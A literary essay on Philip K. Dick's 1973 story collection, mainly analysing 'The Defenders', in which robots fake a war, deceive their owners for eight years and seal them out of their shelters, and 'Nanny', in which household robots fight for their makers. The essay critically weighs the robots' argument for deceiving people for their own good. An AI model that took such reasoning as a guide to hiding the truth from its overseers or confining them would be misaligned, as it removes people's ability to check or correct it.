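# The Book of Philip K. Dick and his early stories of machines beyond human control

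## The 1973 collection and what is in it

*The Book of Philip K. Dick* is a paperback collection of nine science fiction stories by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982). DAW Books of New York published the 187-page book in February 1973 at 95 cents. Dick wrote all nine stories in his twenties, and they had appeared in American magazines between 1953 and 1955. Coronet published the same nine in Britain in July 1977 as *The Turning Wheel and Other Stories*. That edition's copyright page, as transcribed in the Author Wars database entry for *The Turning Wheel and Other Stories*, gives the DAW book as the original.

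Dick was a new and very fast writer when he wrote these stories. He had spent a year at college in Berkeley, California, and worked in a record store. In November 1951 he made his first sale, to the editor Anthony Boucher, whose writing course he had attended. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K*, his first story published in a science fiction magazine was "Beyond Lies the Wub", in the July 1952 *Planet Stories*. In June 1953 he had six stories on the newsstands.

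Lopez Books' sales catalogue *Short Story Appearances by Philip K. Dick* describes the magazines' two main formats: "pulps", which were about the size of a comic book and printed on cheap acidic paper that has since browned, and smaller "digests". The magazines paid by the word and not much, which rewarded a writer who could take one idea quickly to a twist and start on the next. In a 1978 review reprinted in the compilation *Book Reviews from the SF Press*, the novelist Barry Malzberg came to believe that what he had once taken for clumsiness in Dick's style came from having to publish what were in effect first drafts.

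### The nine stories

| Story | First appearance | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| "Nanny" | *Startling Stories*, 1955 | Household robots mind children and fight the robots of rival makers. |
| "The Turning Wheel" | *Science Fiction Stories*, 1954 | In a caste society that believes in reincarnation, a priest investigates a despised sect whose members still tinker with machines. |
| "The Defenders" | *Galaxy*, 1953 | Robots end a war by deceiving the people who own them. |
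| "Adjustment Team" | *Orbit*, 1954 | An office worker arrives late and sees his building as grey ash, because hidden officials are in the middle of altering it. |
| "Psi-Man" | *Imaginative Tales*, 1955 | After a nuclear war a few people with psychic powers heal the sick, and one of them keeps travelling back to try to prevent the war. |
| "The Commuter" | *Amazing Stories*, 1953 | A man asks for a train ticket to a suburb that nobody ever built, and the suburb begins to become real. |
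| "A Present for Pat" | *Startling Stories*, 1954 | A man comes home from Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, with a small live god as a gift for his wife. |
| "Breakfast at Twilight" | *Amazing Stories*, 1954 | A family gets up one morning to find that their house has slipped seven years ahead, into the middle of a war. |
| "Shell Game" | *Galaxy*, 1954 | Colonists who believe they are under constant attack discover that they may be the paranoid patients of a crashed hospital ship. |

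Only "Nanny" and "The Defenders" centre on machines that people made to serve them. "Breakfast at Twilight" comes closest among the other stories, since bombing by robot missiles throws a house through time. The missiles are only marginally relevant, though, because they go where the enemy sent them, nobody in the house expects anything else, and the question of calling them off hardly arises. Dick is concerned there with how close the war already is to an ordinary kitchen.

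"The Turning Wheel" also has machines in it, but it satirizes a religion. The society's holy man is a bard named Elron Hu, a joke on L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who launched the self-help therapy Dianetics in 1950. Dick had a family reason for the joke, since his mother had taken up Dianetics and tried to interest him and his wife Kleo in it. *The Turning Wheel*, a fan page on the story, quotes Kleo's recollection of this. She found it hard to take Hubbard seriously because they had read his science fiction.

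Three others ("Adjustment Team", "The Commuter" and "Shell Game") already deal with the subject that made Dick famous. SF Encyclopedia describes it as the juxtaposition of two levels of reality, one objective and the other a world of appearances that somebody or something imposes on the characters. "Adjustment Team" is the best known of the nine today, perhaps because of this subject, or at least because of its very loose film adaptation, *The Adjustment Bureau* (2011).

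The book is a poor sample of Dick's stories about machines, though he wrote about them constantly in these years. *The Variable Man and Other Stories*, a Publishers Weekly review of a much later selection of his work from 1952 and 1953, mentions "self-repairing and replicating robots" in three stories, none of which is among the nine in this book. Readers often group "Autofac", which *Galaxy* published in 1955, with "Nanny" and "The Defenders", but it is in neither edition of this collection. Ace Books included it in *The Variable Man* in 1957, and Ballantine Books included it in *The Best of Philip K. Dick* in 1977. The collectors' page *Two collections from the seventies* lists the contents of the DAW and Ballantine books, and "Autofac" is only in the Ballantine. It still belongs with "Nanny" and "The Defenders" because its automatic factories keep carrying out an order that nobody can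 cancel, and so escape their users in a way that no machine in the 1973 book does.

### Wollheim and the rejects

Dick's account of how these nine stories came to be collected, which he gave to the interviewer Kevin Briggs and a fan site reprints on its page for *The Book of Philip K. Dick*, does not flatter them. Donald Wollheim, who founded DAW and named it with his initials, had earlier edited Dick at Ace. Dick said that Wollheim wrote to propose a collection just as he was going through his stories to sell a selection to Ballantine, where Betty Ballantine was the editor. Undeterred, Wollheim answered, "Betty and I have different tastes. Give me what Betty doesn't want." Dick did so. Wollheim complained that the stories were Betty Ballantine's rejects and not very good, and Dick replied that the price was not very good either, but Wollheim grumpily published them anyway.

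Dick told this story for laughs years afterwards. The first problem with it is that DAW published its collection in February 1973, while the Ballantine book did not appear until March 1977. The anecdote could still be true, because Dick mentions only going through his stories for Ballantine, and a publisher can hold a collection for a long time before releasing it. He also says that Betty Ballantine was "still" the editor, which suggests that she had left by the time he told the story and that the project continued after her departure.

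The contents are harder to reconcile with that account. "Breakfast at Twilight" is in both books, so if Ballantine turned it down before 1973, it later reversed that decision. The Ballantine book also includes "A Little Something for Us Tempunauts", which was first published in 1974, so its final list cannot be the one that existed when Wollheim chose his stories.

The absence of the other eight DAW stories from the Ballantine book is only weak evidence that they were rejects. Dick had published more than a hundred stories by then. If one editor had drawn nineteen of them at random and another had drawn nine, the two lists would probably have shared one or two stories, and the actual lists share one.

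Most likely, Wollheim did buy the stories cheaply after Ballantine had taken first pick, and Ballantine went on revising its own selection for some years. "Rejects" then fairly describes how Wollheim acquired the stories, but it is not a reliable guide to which ones Ballantine finally wanted, and still less to how good they are. If this account is roughly right, it may also explain why the DAW book has so few stories about machines. Ballantine took "Autofac", as well as "Second Variety", about weapons that build new kinds of themselves, and "The Electric Ant", about a man who finds out that he is a robot.

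### Reception

Critics took little notice of the book. *Book Reviews from the SF Press* covers magazine reviews of Dick from 1955 into the 1980s, but it includes nothing on the collection between a January 1973 review of his novel *We Can Build You* and the 1974 reviews of *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*. Reviewers could easily overlook a paperback of twenty-year-old magazine stories. Some readers did like it, though. The book database entry Author Wars' *The Best of Philip K. Dick* records that the 1973 book was nominated in the reprint collection category of the 1974 poll run by *Locus*, the field's trade magazine.

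The British edition got at least one review, by Phil Stephensen-Payne in the August 1977 issue of *Paperback Parlour*, a review magazine he edited. He reviewed it together with three of Dick's novels. The issue covered more than fifty books in eight pages, so the review was probably no more than a few lines long.

Later opinion of the stories is mixed, but kinder than Wollheim's. The fan page on *The Book of Philip K. Dick* calls only one story a "clunker", "A Present for Pat", and gives its top rating, five stars, only to "The Defenders". A Strange Horizons reviewer found everything from masterpieces to total duds in a volume of Dick's collected stories that includes "Adjustment Team", and cited "A Present for Pat" as an example of "pure bizarrerie". Amazing Stories' *Renamed SF Site Review* (2026) finds a lot of interesting reading in two other volumes of the collected stories, but "relatively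 few moments of brilliance". That last judgment seems about right for the nine stories as a group. The case for "The Defenders" and "Nanny" rests more on their ideas than on their prose.

### War and automation in the early 1950s

Those ideas came from two public worries of the time. The first was nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, about two months before *Galaxy* printed "The Defenders". American schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks. Four of the nine stories take place during or after a third world war. Malzberg thought critics had missed how much war mattered to the early Dick. "If craziness was his second grand theme, war was his first," he wrote in the 1978 review, and he credited Dick with some courage for writing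 about war as a settled part of social life.

The other worry was automation, then a new word. The best-known person predicting it was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked during the Second World War on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving planes. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he presented a general theory of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the result of its last action and uses it to correct the next one, as a thermostat does when it turns off the furnace in a warm room. A factory with enough feedback can run without anyone watching it. Wiener saw that this could hurt wages, and in 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, in a letter. By October 1955 a committee of the US Congress was holding hearings on automation, and "Autofac" came out in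 *Galaxy* the next month.

Wiener had another fear, which bears more closely on Dick's machines than unemployment does. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a charm for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener argued that a machine that makes decisions need not make the ones its users would have made or would accept, even if it gives them exactly what they asked for. Dick could have reached the same idea without reading Wiener, from dealing with people who take instructions too literally, but his first readers were meeting the question in their newspapers as well as in *Galaxy*.

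Wiener feared loss of control, which means that the people who own or depend on a machine can no longer make it do, or stop doing, what they want. The definition includes people who depend on the machine because those who suffer from it are not always its owners. A whole district can depend on a factory that nobody living there owns. Loss of control does not require harm. If a machine no longer responded to its owners but left them better off, they would still have lost control of it.

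In Dick's three machine stories, people lose control in different ways. The robots in "The Defenders" disregard their orders. In "Nanny", the robot serves the company that made it, at the expense of the family that bought it. The factories in "Autofac" follow their order perfectly, but nobody alive can cancel it.

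## "The Defenders": robots that end a war by deceiving their owners

At the start of Dick's "The Defenders", the United States and the Soviet Union have been at war for eight years, and everybody on Earth lives in shelters deep underground. Radiation would kill a person on the surface, so radiation-proof robots called leadys do the fighting there. The lower classes of leady carry loads and stand guard, while the A-class leadys can talk and make decisions. Shafts called the Tubes carry weapons up from the shelters and bring down film, reports and the occasional leady.

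Dick wrote the story in 1952 and sent it straight to H. L. Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, who liked it enough to put it on the cover of the January 1953 issue. It opens at breakfast. Taylor, a technician who helps plan the war effort, reads with satisfaction that his side has bombed Moscow again. His wife Mary can no longer bear the newsreels, because one showed San Francisco with its bridge lying in the water. The food is synthetic, the newspaper tears when Taylor turns the page, and an unmade bed at inspection is punished with a fine. The blogger Steve (2023), in *SF Stories I'm Reading*, praises Dick for making readers feel how oppressive life underground is, even though technology has made it as comfortable as possible.

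### The cold robots

Commander Franks of Internal Security occasionally questions an A-class leady in person because he does not want to rely on the video link alone. The interviewers sit behind a lead wall, which is less trouble than washing the robot but keeps them too far away to notice whether it is radioactive. Franks has nevertheless discovered that a leady fresh from the surface was "cold", or not radioactive, though he is interrupted before he can explain how he noticed. One cold robot could be an accident, so he sends for another, this time with Taylor and his superior, Moss, watching.

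Franks asks the leady whether a few people in lead-lined suits could survive on the surface. It doubts they could, and says that conditions have grown steadily worse and that the Soviets have a new mine that chases anything that moves. Franks then passes it a metal plate, supposedly a sample of shielding, which short-circuits it. Soldiers run a radiation counter over the motionless robot and find that it is not radioactive either.

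This is decent detective work. Everything else Franks knows about the surface, including the air samples, has come from the leadys, so he could have compared their reports for years without catching them out. The counter gives him a measurement that doesn't depend on their reports. The robot's casing was suitably dented and charred, but the leadys had overlooked the radiation.

Franks plans an expedition, but before it can leave, loudspeakers wake the shelter with news of an enormous Soviet attack and an order for everyone to go to the factories. Moss is sure that the attack is fake and that Security has forced the leadys to act. The timing is suspicious, since the leady Franks questioned knew people were considering a visit when it went back up the Tube. Franks cheerfully uses the attack as his excuse for going, arguing that if it is so serious, Security ought to see it in person.

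He, Moss and Taylor go up unannounced, and twelve soldiers follow fifteen minutes later. After a standoff and a short gunfight, they walk out onto a hillside just before dawn. A rooster crows, and then daylight shows woods, farmhouses and a windmill. An A-class leady admits that the war stopped as soon as people left the surface.

### How the hoax works

The leadys take the men to a long, low building where staffs of robots fake the war. Two of them are photographing a table-top model of San Francisco in ruins, with a broken bridge. This is the picture that upset Mary. The real San Francisco is intact, because the leadys repaired the damage from the first weeks of the war. They carefully make each false item agree with all the others.

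The weapons were real, but the leadys destroyed them as fast as they arrived and kept ordering more. In the interview with Franks, the leady complains about a shortage of single-seat pursuit craft, as a real army would. The Soviet leadys have been deceiving their own side in the same way.

The owners of these machines therefore lost control of them in the first weeks of the war and took eight years to find out, partly because the leadys still obey orders that make no difference. When Franks tells a guard to fetch an A-class leady, it hesitates and then goes. The leadys also maintain the streets, gardens and water mains so that "the owners", as they call people, will be pleased when they come home. They disobey only the order to fight, which is what they were built to do.

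### What the leadys may not do

Killing fifteen men would have kept the secret, but the leadys cannot do it because of what their leader calls "the restrictions placed on us regarding human life". Dick never gives the wording of these restrictions, but many of his readers would have thought of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his story "Runaround" (1942). Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must also obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two.

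Reviewers disagree about whether the leadys follow Asimov's laws. SFF Remembrance's blog review *The Defenders* says that Dick seems to conform to them, while Tangent Online's *The Defenders*, a note on the radio version, suggests that nobody programmed the leadys with them. The leadys do keep the ban on injuring people. They let the soldiers shoot them to pieces without firing back, which also fits the low priority Asimov gave self-preservation. They disobey, but Asimov's laws would allow that if obeying meant continuing a nuclear war.

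Asimov had already used a similar idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In that story, computers that run the world's economy quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity is safer with the computers in charge. When asked why they disobeyed, however, the leadys give a theory of history, and they never appeal to a duty to keep humanity safe.

SFF Remembrance also asks what use a soldier is if it cannot hurt people. The only answer consistent with the story is that both populations are underground, so leadys would be fighting other leadys and wrecking empty cities.

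The ban still lets the leadys lie to people and coerce them. They begin with false warnings that the surface is lethal, that the new Soviet attack is heading for this spot, and that the men's suits will protect them for only fifty more minutes. When Franks insists on staying to see the sunrise, the leadys surround the three men and march them back to the Tube. There the twelve soldiers step out of the lift. The leadys' leader says it could still send everyone down by force, but neither side can risk injuring the other. The soldiers panic and shoot it mid-sentence. "They can't fire back," Franks says calmly, and he calls the whole display another bluff.

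He is right about the firing, but he wrongly concludes that the robots are harmless or, as he puts it later, that "they can't lay hands on us". The leader has just told him that they can. The rule forbids injury, and a robot can push a man into a lift without injuring him.

After the sunrise, Franks orders the leadys away from the mouth of the Tube. "As you wish," one of them answers, and they step aside to reveal a plug of cooling metal. While he was looking at the view, they had fused the Tube shut with heat bombs. Nobody was hurt, but the fifteen men can no longer go home.

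A rule against harming people left the leadys free to lie to the whole human race and lock it up. Whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of a weapon that might turn on its own side. Bans on lying and confinement would have closed these two gaps, but the makers would have had to think of them beforehand. They would also have had to decide what counts as harm. Most people would call eight years in a metal shelter harmful, but the leadys either do not count it as harm or consider it a smaller harm than the war.

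### The argument for keeping the secret

The leadys' spokesman says they could not continue the war until they had analysed it to find out what it was for. Their reasoning has the following steps.

1. War has no purpose except to meet a human need. As a culture ages and loses its aims, people who want to replace it come into conflict with people who want to keep it, and a shared hatred of outsiders stops them from destroying it between them.
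2. This is the last such war, because people have united into larger and larger groups and only two halves of the world are left to join.
3. The hatred is wearing out, and fatigue is taking its place.
4. People who learned the truth now would start fighting again.
5. The hoax must therefore go on for a while longer.

The leady's account of what war is for has some truth in it. Governments in trouble at home do find foreign enemies useful, and sociologists have long observed that conflict with outsiders can pull a group together. But the account is weak as a general theory of war. People also fight over land, out of fear and by miscalculation, and a war can break a society as easily as unite it. Russia entered the First World War as a shaky empire and left it in revolution and civil war. The leady claims to have found many examples in history but does not name one.

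The claim that this is the last war rests on a trend, "from family to tribe to city-state to nation to hemisphere", but large groups also break up. British India had split into two countries in 1947, five years before Dick wrote the story, and the two were at war within months. The claim also fits badly with the theory of what war is for. If an ageing culture needs an outside enemy to keep it from tearing itself apart, a single world culture would be in the worst position, since it would have nobody outside it to hate. The leady answers that by then humanity will have grown up and have no hatred left. It may be right, but it gives no reason to expect people to unite and grow up at the same time.

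The leadys think the hatred is wearing out, but Mary and Taylor offer little evidence of it. Mary tells Taylor that they might as well all go up and die at once "instead of dying slowly down here, like vermin", but she may only be sick of the shelter and could still hate the Russians. Taylor is bored and irritable, yet he enjoys the bombing of Moscow over his coffee. The leadys also stoke the hatred by supplying a fresh Soviet outrage whenever the shelter needs one. The soldiers on the hillside are much better evidence for the leadys' view. When Franks proposes to use the party's fifteen guns to do as much damage as possible, most of his men have already taken off their helmets and drifted outside, and a few are climbing down the slope.

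Franks himself is stronger evidence than the leadys' account of history that people would start fighting again. In a bleakly funny scene, he takes Moss and Taylor aside a few minutes after learning that there is no war, that the cities are standing and that both sides were fooled. He points out that the Soviets do not know this yet, which gives the Americans an edge. With a hundred top-level men, he says, they could take over again and "restore things as they should be". Moss sees the point at once, and Taylor raises no objection.

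However, it does not prove as much as they need. Franks's plan depends on one side knowing the truth while the other does not. The leadys control what both populations see, so they could have told both on the same day and given neither an edge. Franks is also a security commander whose whole career is the war, and the story does not show how Mary or the factory workers would have taken the news. Part of what he wants is to get the Earth's surface back from the machines, which a pacifist might want too.

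Even if people would have tried to fight, the leadys did not necessarily have to lie to them. The leadys destroy every weapon that comes up, and they can close the Tubes. According to their spokesman, a Soviet party broke through several months ago, and the Soviets underground have been trying to cut new Tubes ever since, but the leadys have sealed each one as it appeared. Evidently they can keep the peace for months by blocking the way up. They could fairly reply that a frightened population digs less than an angry one and that somebody would eventually get through, but that would make the hoax convenient rather than necessary.

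That convenience has to be weighed against eight years of work by the whole human race. Dick describes pale, stooped men and women going back and forth to the factories under artificial light to make guns that robots will scrap on arrival. Nobody could have agreed to this, because the scheme works only on people who do not know about it. The leadys decide from their own observations when humanity is ready for it to end, and nobody can check their judgment.

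The leadys refused to fight, and they hid that refusal from their owners. The refusal is much easier to justify, because it saved the cities and very probably the species. The deception is justified only if every step of their argument holds, including the weak ones.

### Whose side is Dick on?

Most critics read the story as approving of the robots. Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a bibliography of fiction about atomic war, describes them as "wiser than humans" without apparent irony. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, sees them as saving humanity from itself. He contrasts the leadys, which can judge a situation by its consequences, with the single-purpose killing machines of Dick's "Second Variety". Barlow adds that the robots deserve neither praise nor blame, because people made them and so are responsible for what they do. That conclusion seems hasty, because the makers wanted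 a war and the leadys themselves decided to fake one, which seems to make them answerable for the eight years of deception.

Other reviews are less approving. The World Dick Made's *The Defenders* calls the scheme "kind of dubious" but also rather cute. SFF Remembrance calls the leadys "a benevolent dictatorship" and says trusting them is out of character for Dick. At the end, the stranded Americans meet some stranded Russians. The two groups are hostile at first, but then they laugh and fly off to farm together while the leady talks about the end of war. Steve found this ending too happy and too sudden. SFF Remembrance raises the possibility that Gold, who was known for rewriting his authors' work, helped shape it, but offers no evidence beyond how the ending feels.

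Dick seems to have known about the complaint. In "Waterspider", a story he wrote in 1963, time travellers question the real science fiction writer Poul Anderson about "The Defenders", and Anderson says he thought it was very good except for the ending. In the travellers' history, the robots' hoax really happened, and people saw through it because they had read Dick's story.

On balance, the 1953 text sides with the leadys. Franks, their one real opponent, changes his mind, and Taylor ends by thinking that people will soon be living "like rational human beings instead of blindly hating moles". Dick makes Taylor's departure cold, though. Mary had told Taylor that she would never see him again if he went up, and at the end he looks back at where the Tube was, hates to leave her, shrugs and gets into the ship.

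Readers of the time could compare "The Defenders" with a much darker version of the same idea, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). In that story, small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services free, under a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They soon forbid nearly everything because it might be dangerous, and they operate on the brains of people who object to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them and fails, and they operate on him too. The hero is left sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

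Williamson's humanoids and the leadys both exist because of a terrible war, and both overrule people for the people's own good. The leadys look better mainly because they promise to give the world back, whereas the humanoids' care has no end. The leadys also leave people's minds alone and expect the stranded men to grow their own food. But the men on the hillside have only the leadys' word that the arrangement is temporary, and the leadys have been lying to them for eight years, while the humanoids are at least open about what they are doing.

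### The radio play and *The Penultimate Truth*

The story reached a much larger audience on 22 May 1956, when the NBC radio series *X Minus One* broadcast a half-hour version. According to SF Encyclopedia's *X Minus One*, the programme had partnered with *Galaxy* that February and took most of its stories from the magazine. The scriptwriter, George Lefferts, added a scientist's daughter as a love interest and turned the Russians into an "Asian Confederation". Tangent Online suggests that he may have had the Korean War in mind, or that the network may not have wanted to provoke Moscow. A station in Kalamazoo, Michigan, used the script again in 1974, according to RadioGoldin's catalogue entry *The Defenders*.

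Dick returned to the idea in the novel *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), where the robots no longer hold a position of trust. People again live underground and build weapons for a war that has ended, this time thirteen years earlier. The weapons are the robots themselves, their name now spelled "leadies". The liars are now a small human ruling class from both sides, which has divided the surface into private estates and uses the robots as servants and guards. Speechwriters write the speeches of Talbot Yancy, a beloved wartime leader who is actually a mechanical dummy.

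These machines do exactly what their masters tell them, but the people underground are no better off, because the robots they depend on answer to somebody else. The change also removes the best thing about the leadys of 1953, that they gained nothing from the lie. The novel's rulers gain parks and mansions from it, so they have every reason to decide that humanity is not ready yet.

Near the end, a broadcast announces that the war is over, without admitting that it ended years ago. Nicholas St. James, who has come up from one of the shelters, talks with a speechwriter about how the authorities will explain the forests and well-kept estates that people are about to see. He suggests that they could call the false war a kindness that kept everyone safely underground until the radiation had faded.

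## "Nanny": household robots built to fight each other

The robots in Dick's "Nanny" (1955) also answer to somebody other than the people who depend on them. Tom and Mary Fields own a Nanny, a household robot that wakes their children, Jean and Bobby, takes them to school, watches them play and brings them home for dinner. The parents do not know that its manufacturer also designed it to fight Nannies made by other companies.

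According to the fan page *Nanny*, Dick wrote this story and two others in eleven days in August 1952, and his agent received it on the 26th. *Startling Stories* did not print it until spring 1955.

The Fieldses' Nanny is a green metal ball, flattened underneath, with treads, eyes on stalks and a magnetic grapple behind a door on each side. It never speaks. The children ride on its back, and they once cried constantly while it was away for repairs. The story mentions no rule against harming people like the one the leadys have. Nanny has shoved a bully and tipped a drunk into the gutter, and the parents are glad of it. It also has a pointed, reinforced nose and extra plates welded on at both ends, which make it look almost like a tank, but apparently neither parent has wondered why it needs this armour.

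### The fight in the back yard

Mary has heard Nanny slip downstairs at night and go out the back door. Dick sets this up like a horror story, and many of his readers must have expected the robot to turn on the children. Instead it patrols the lawn until a larger blue Nanny breaks through the rotten fence. Mecho-Products, which made the blue one, is known for its robots' steel jaws, and this one also has the optional power-driven cutting edge. The green Nanny is a lighter, medium-priced model from Service Industries. They fight in complete silence, so nobody wakes up.

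The green Nanny attacks because it was built to. Its "fierce joy" makes it sound like an animal that has got loose, but the scene ends by calling the fight the "ultimate task for which each had been designed". The robot is not rebelling, since it has no grievance against the family and nobody in the house has ever told it not to fight. Its stealth is presumably also part of the design, because customers who saw a fight in the first week would have wanted a refund.

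In the morning Nanny has a smashed eye and a dangling grapple, and Tom wonders whether a big dog did it. The family's green Nanny won the fight, but Dick mentions this only later, when he describes the blue one lying in pieces beyond the fence. The Fieldses still have a limping robot and a repair bill, and they had only just paid for the previous repair, which Tom blamed on the children.

The serviceman at Service Industries wearily guesses that one of Mecho's new jaw models did the damage, and adds that his own firm has a cheaper equivalent. He advises Tom to trade the robot in, because new models are coming out in a month or so and something will soon destroy this one anyway. "Mister, it's obsolete," he says of a model about three years old. Tom angrily insists on a repair, and as he signs the form, two more damaged Nannies arrive.

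The firms therefore barely hide that their Nannies are built to fight. Mecho's advertisements stress the jaw, and somebody paid extra for the blue Nanny's cutting edge. The firms seem to leave out only what the equipment is for, and their staff discuss that openly once a customer brings in a wrecked Nanny.

### In the park

The repaired Nanny is slow and smells of burning oil. It follows the children to a lake in the park, where Bobby asks what happens to Nannies when they get old, and Jean tells him they go to heaven. Then Phyllis Casworthy, a girl they know, comes across the grass with an orange Nanny, the largest their own green Nanny has ever seen.

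The green Nanny goes rigid and puts out its grapples. Bobby orders it to come home, and then both children beg. Phyllis calls her Nanny back. Both robots ignore them, and the orange one batters the green one to pieces with a metal mace on a cable.

The family loses control of Nanny here. Nanny has refused the children before, as when they wanted a policeman's motorcycle, but then it was doing what their parents would have wanted. Now it leaves them alone beside a lake to fight for a company's market share. Dick marks the change by calling Nanny "she" while it trudges along behind the children and "it" as soon as the orange robot comes near, as he did in the scene in the yard at night.

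Strictly speaking, the Fieldses never had this kind of control, and nobody tries to use it until the scene in the park. The story does not show whether Tom could have called the robot off. But when a sales clerk later lists the extras on a new model, he offers a screen for watching the fight from the living room and never mentions a way to stop it.

### Who gains

Tom buys that new model, the Imperator Deluxe, the same evening from a third firm, Allied Domestic. It is a huge black machine with four arms and a ram, and it can engage an opponent within fifteen seconds of being switched on. Tom grabs the clerk by the lapel and accuses the companies of building Nannies to destroy each other. The clerk is indignant only at the suggestion that Allied's models lose, and he readily agrees that a wrecked Nanny means another sale. "It's nobody's fault, sir," he says, and tells Tom that he has no choice.

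The clerk is partly right about who is at fault. If a firm sold a peaceful Nanny, its rivals' robots would soon smash it and the firm would lose customers, as Service Industries has just lost Tom. Each firm therefore has its own reason to add weapons, even without a secret agreement. But the firms profit from the fighting at the families' expense.

When the crate arrives, Tom hands Mary the 90-day warranty and tells the children they can go to the park whenever they like. The next day something huge and black destroys the orange Nanny. When Phyllis's father, Andrew Casworthy, hears the news, he stalks out to his car while his wife asks whether they can afford another. He wants the biggest Nanny there is, and he knows that some manufacturer will design a new size for him if necessary.

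By this time Tom no longer objects to his Nanny fighting. The machine now does what he wants because he has changed, though it looks as if he has regained control.

### Why both families keep buying

The two fathers are in an arms race. Each buys a stronger robot in response to the other, so both pay more and neither is safer for long. Both men are angry, but even a calm family would have trouble staying out of it, as some invented numbers show.

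Suppose that replacing a wrecked Nanny costs $800, trading up to a bigger model costs $300, and a bigger Nanny always beats a smaller one without being damaged. (Dick's story doesn't always follow this last rule, since the green Nanny beats the blue one.) When two Nannies of equal size fight, one wrecks the other. Each family has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is half of $800, or $400.

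| Expected cost to each family (invented numbers) | The Casworthys keep their Nanny | The Casworthys buy a bigger one |
|---|---|---|
| The Fieldses keep their Nanny | Fieldses $400, Casworthys $400 | Fieldses $800, Casworthys $300 |
| The Fieldses buy a bigger one | Fieldses $300, Casworthys $800 | Fieldses $700, Casworthys $700 |

Whatever the Casworthys do, the Fieldses pay $100 less if they buy a new Nanny. They pay $300 instead of $400 if the Casworthys keep their old one, and $700 instead of $800 if the Casworthys buy. The same holds for the Casworthys, so both families buy and pay $700 each, when they could have paid $400 each by keeping what they had. Each family's chance of losing its Nanny is still one in two. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the first version in 1950.

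The robot firms receive everything the families pay, which is $800 if neither family trades up and $1,400 if both do. A bigger Nanny in this example saves its buyer $400 in expected losses, whatever the other family does. The firms could therefore raise the upgrade price to $399 and still sell to both families.

The two families could agree not to trade up, much as countries usually end an arms race with a treaty. Each family would save $300, but their robots would keep fighting and each would still expect to lose $400. To end the fights, they would have to give up Nannies altogether, and Mary doubts that the children would be safe without one.

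### The Cold War and planned obsolescence

"Nanny" can easily be read as a story about the Cold War. Dick wrote it when the United States and the Soviet Union were answering each other's weapons with bigger ones, and new bombers went out of date in a few years. Tom's promise to his children that there is nothing left to be afraid of resembles what governments say about a new weapon, and it holds for only about a day.

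The reading does not fit the sellers. American aircraft companies did not sell bombers to Moscow, whereas in "Nanny" a single industry arms every household on the street. Basil Zaharoff, the arms dealer who sold a submarine to Greece in the 1880s and then two to its enemy Turkey, is a closer match. The superpowers were also already hostile to each other, and their bombers took off only when ordered. In the story, the Fieldses and the Casworthys have nothing against each other until their Nannies fight.

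Dick's "Foster, You're Dead!", written the following year, fits the Cold War much better. A boy named Mike Foster is miserable because everyone else at school has a bomb shelter and his father will not buy one. His father gives in, but almost at once the Soviets develop a weapon that can get through the shelter, so owners must buy an attachment. The father complains that people can do without a new car but have to buy this or die. The shelter companies profit from fear of bombs they did not make, whereas in "Nanny" the same firms make both the danger and the protection from it.

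That makes the story at least as much about planned obsolescence, which means designing or marketing a product so that its buyers must soon replace it. The World Dick Made's *Nanny* reads it this way. *Made to Break* (Slade, 2009), a history of the practice, goes too far in calling deliberate obsolescence "a uniquely American invention", because German and Dutch companies belonged to the cartel that agreed in the 1920s to limit the life of light bulbs. But Dick's readers knew the American version well. General Motors had been changing its cars' looks every year since the 1920s so that owners would tire of the old ones.

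The firms in "Nanny" make new models that destroy the old ones. A driver could ignore his neighbour's new Chevrolet and keep his old car, but when Tom tries to keep his old Nanny, a newer one destroys it on the next trip to the park. Unlike the automatic factories in "Autofac", which overproduce whether or not anybody wants the goods, these firms still need customers.

The fan page *Nanny* compares the story to the work of Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth. Their satire *Gravy Planet*, in which advertising agencies run the world, was appearing in *Galaxy* the summer Dick wrote "Nanny", and he may well have been reading it.

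Academic critics have mostly preferred Dick's novels. Freedman (1988), in *Editorial Introduction*, argues that commodities and conspiracies define Dick's fictional worlds, and considers him essentially a writer of the 1960s. One example he gives is the apartment door in *Ubik* (1969) that demands five cents to open and threatens to sue. "Nanny" already features commodities in 1952, but there is hardly a conspiracy, because clerks openly explain the business to customers who ask.

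The abstract of John Huntington's article "Philip K. Dick: Authenticity and Insincerity", in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1988), connects the way Dick put his stories together with the science fiction writer A. E. van Vogt's rule that a new idea should come along every 800 words. Huntington thinks the resulting shifts let Dick avoid rigorous thinking but also let him reach serious subjects. His examples are later novels, and "Nanny" does not fit this pattern well. At about 7,000 words it should have eight or nine new ideas, but it has essentially one, which Dick repeats with larger and larger robots. The most abrupt shift, the jump to the Casworthys at the end, has the clear purpose of showing another father doing exactly what Tom did.

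In a more useful abstract, also in Science Fiction Studies, Eric Rabkin argues that Dick understood how mass production makes each object worth less, and disliked it even while accepting that people depend on mass-produced goods. In the park, Bobby loyally insists that his family's Nanny is nicer than the bigger orange one. That evening, with the old Nanny in pieces on the grass, he looks into the new one's crate and can hardly wait for morning.

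### "The People's Choice"

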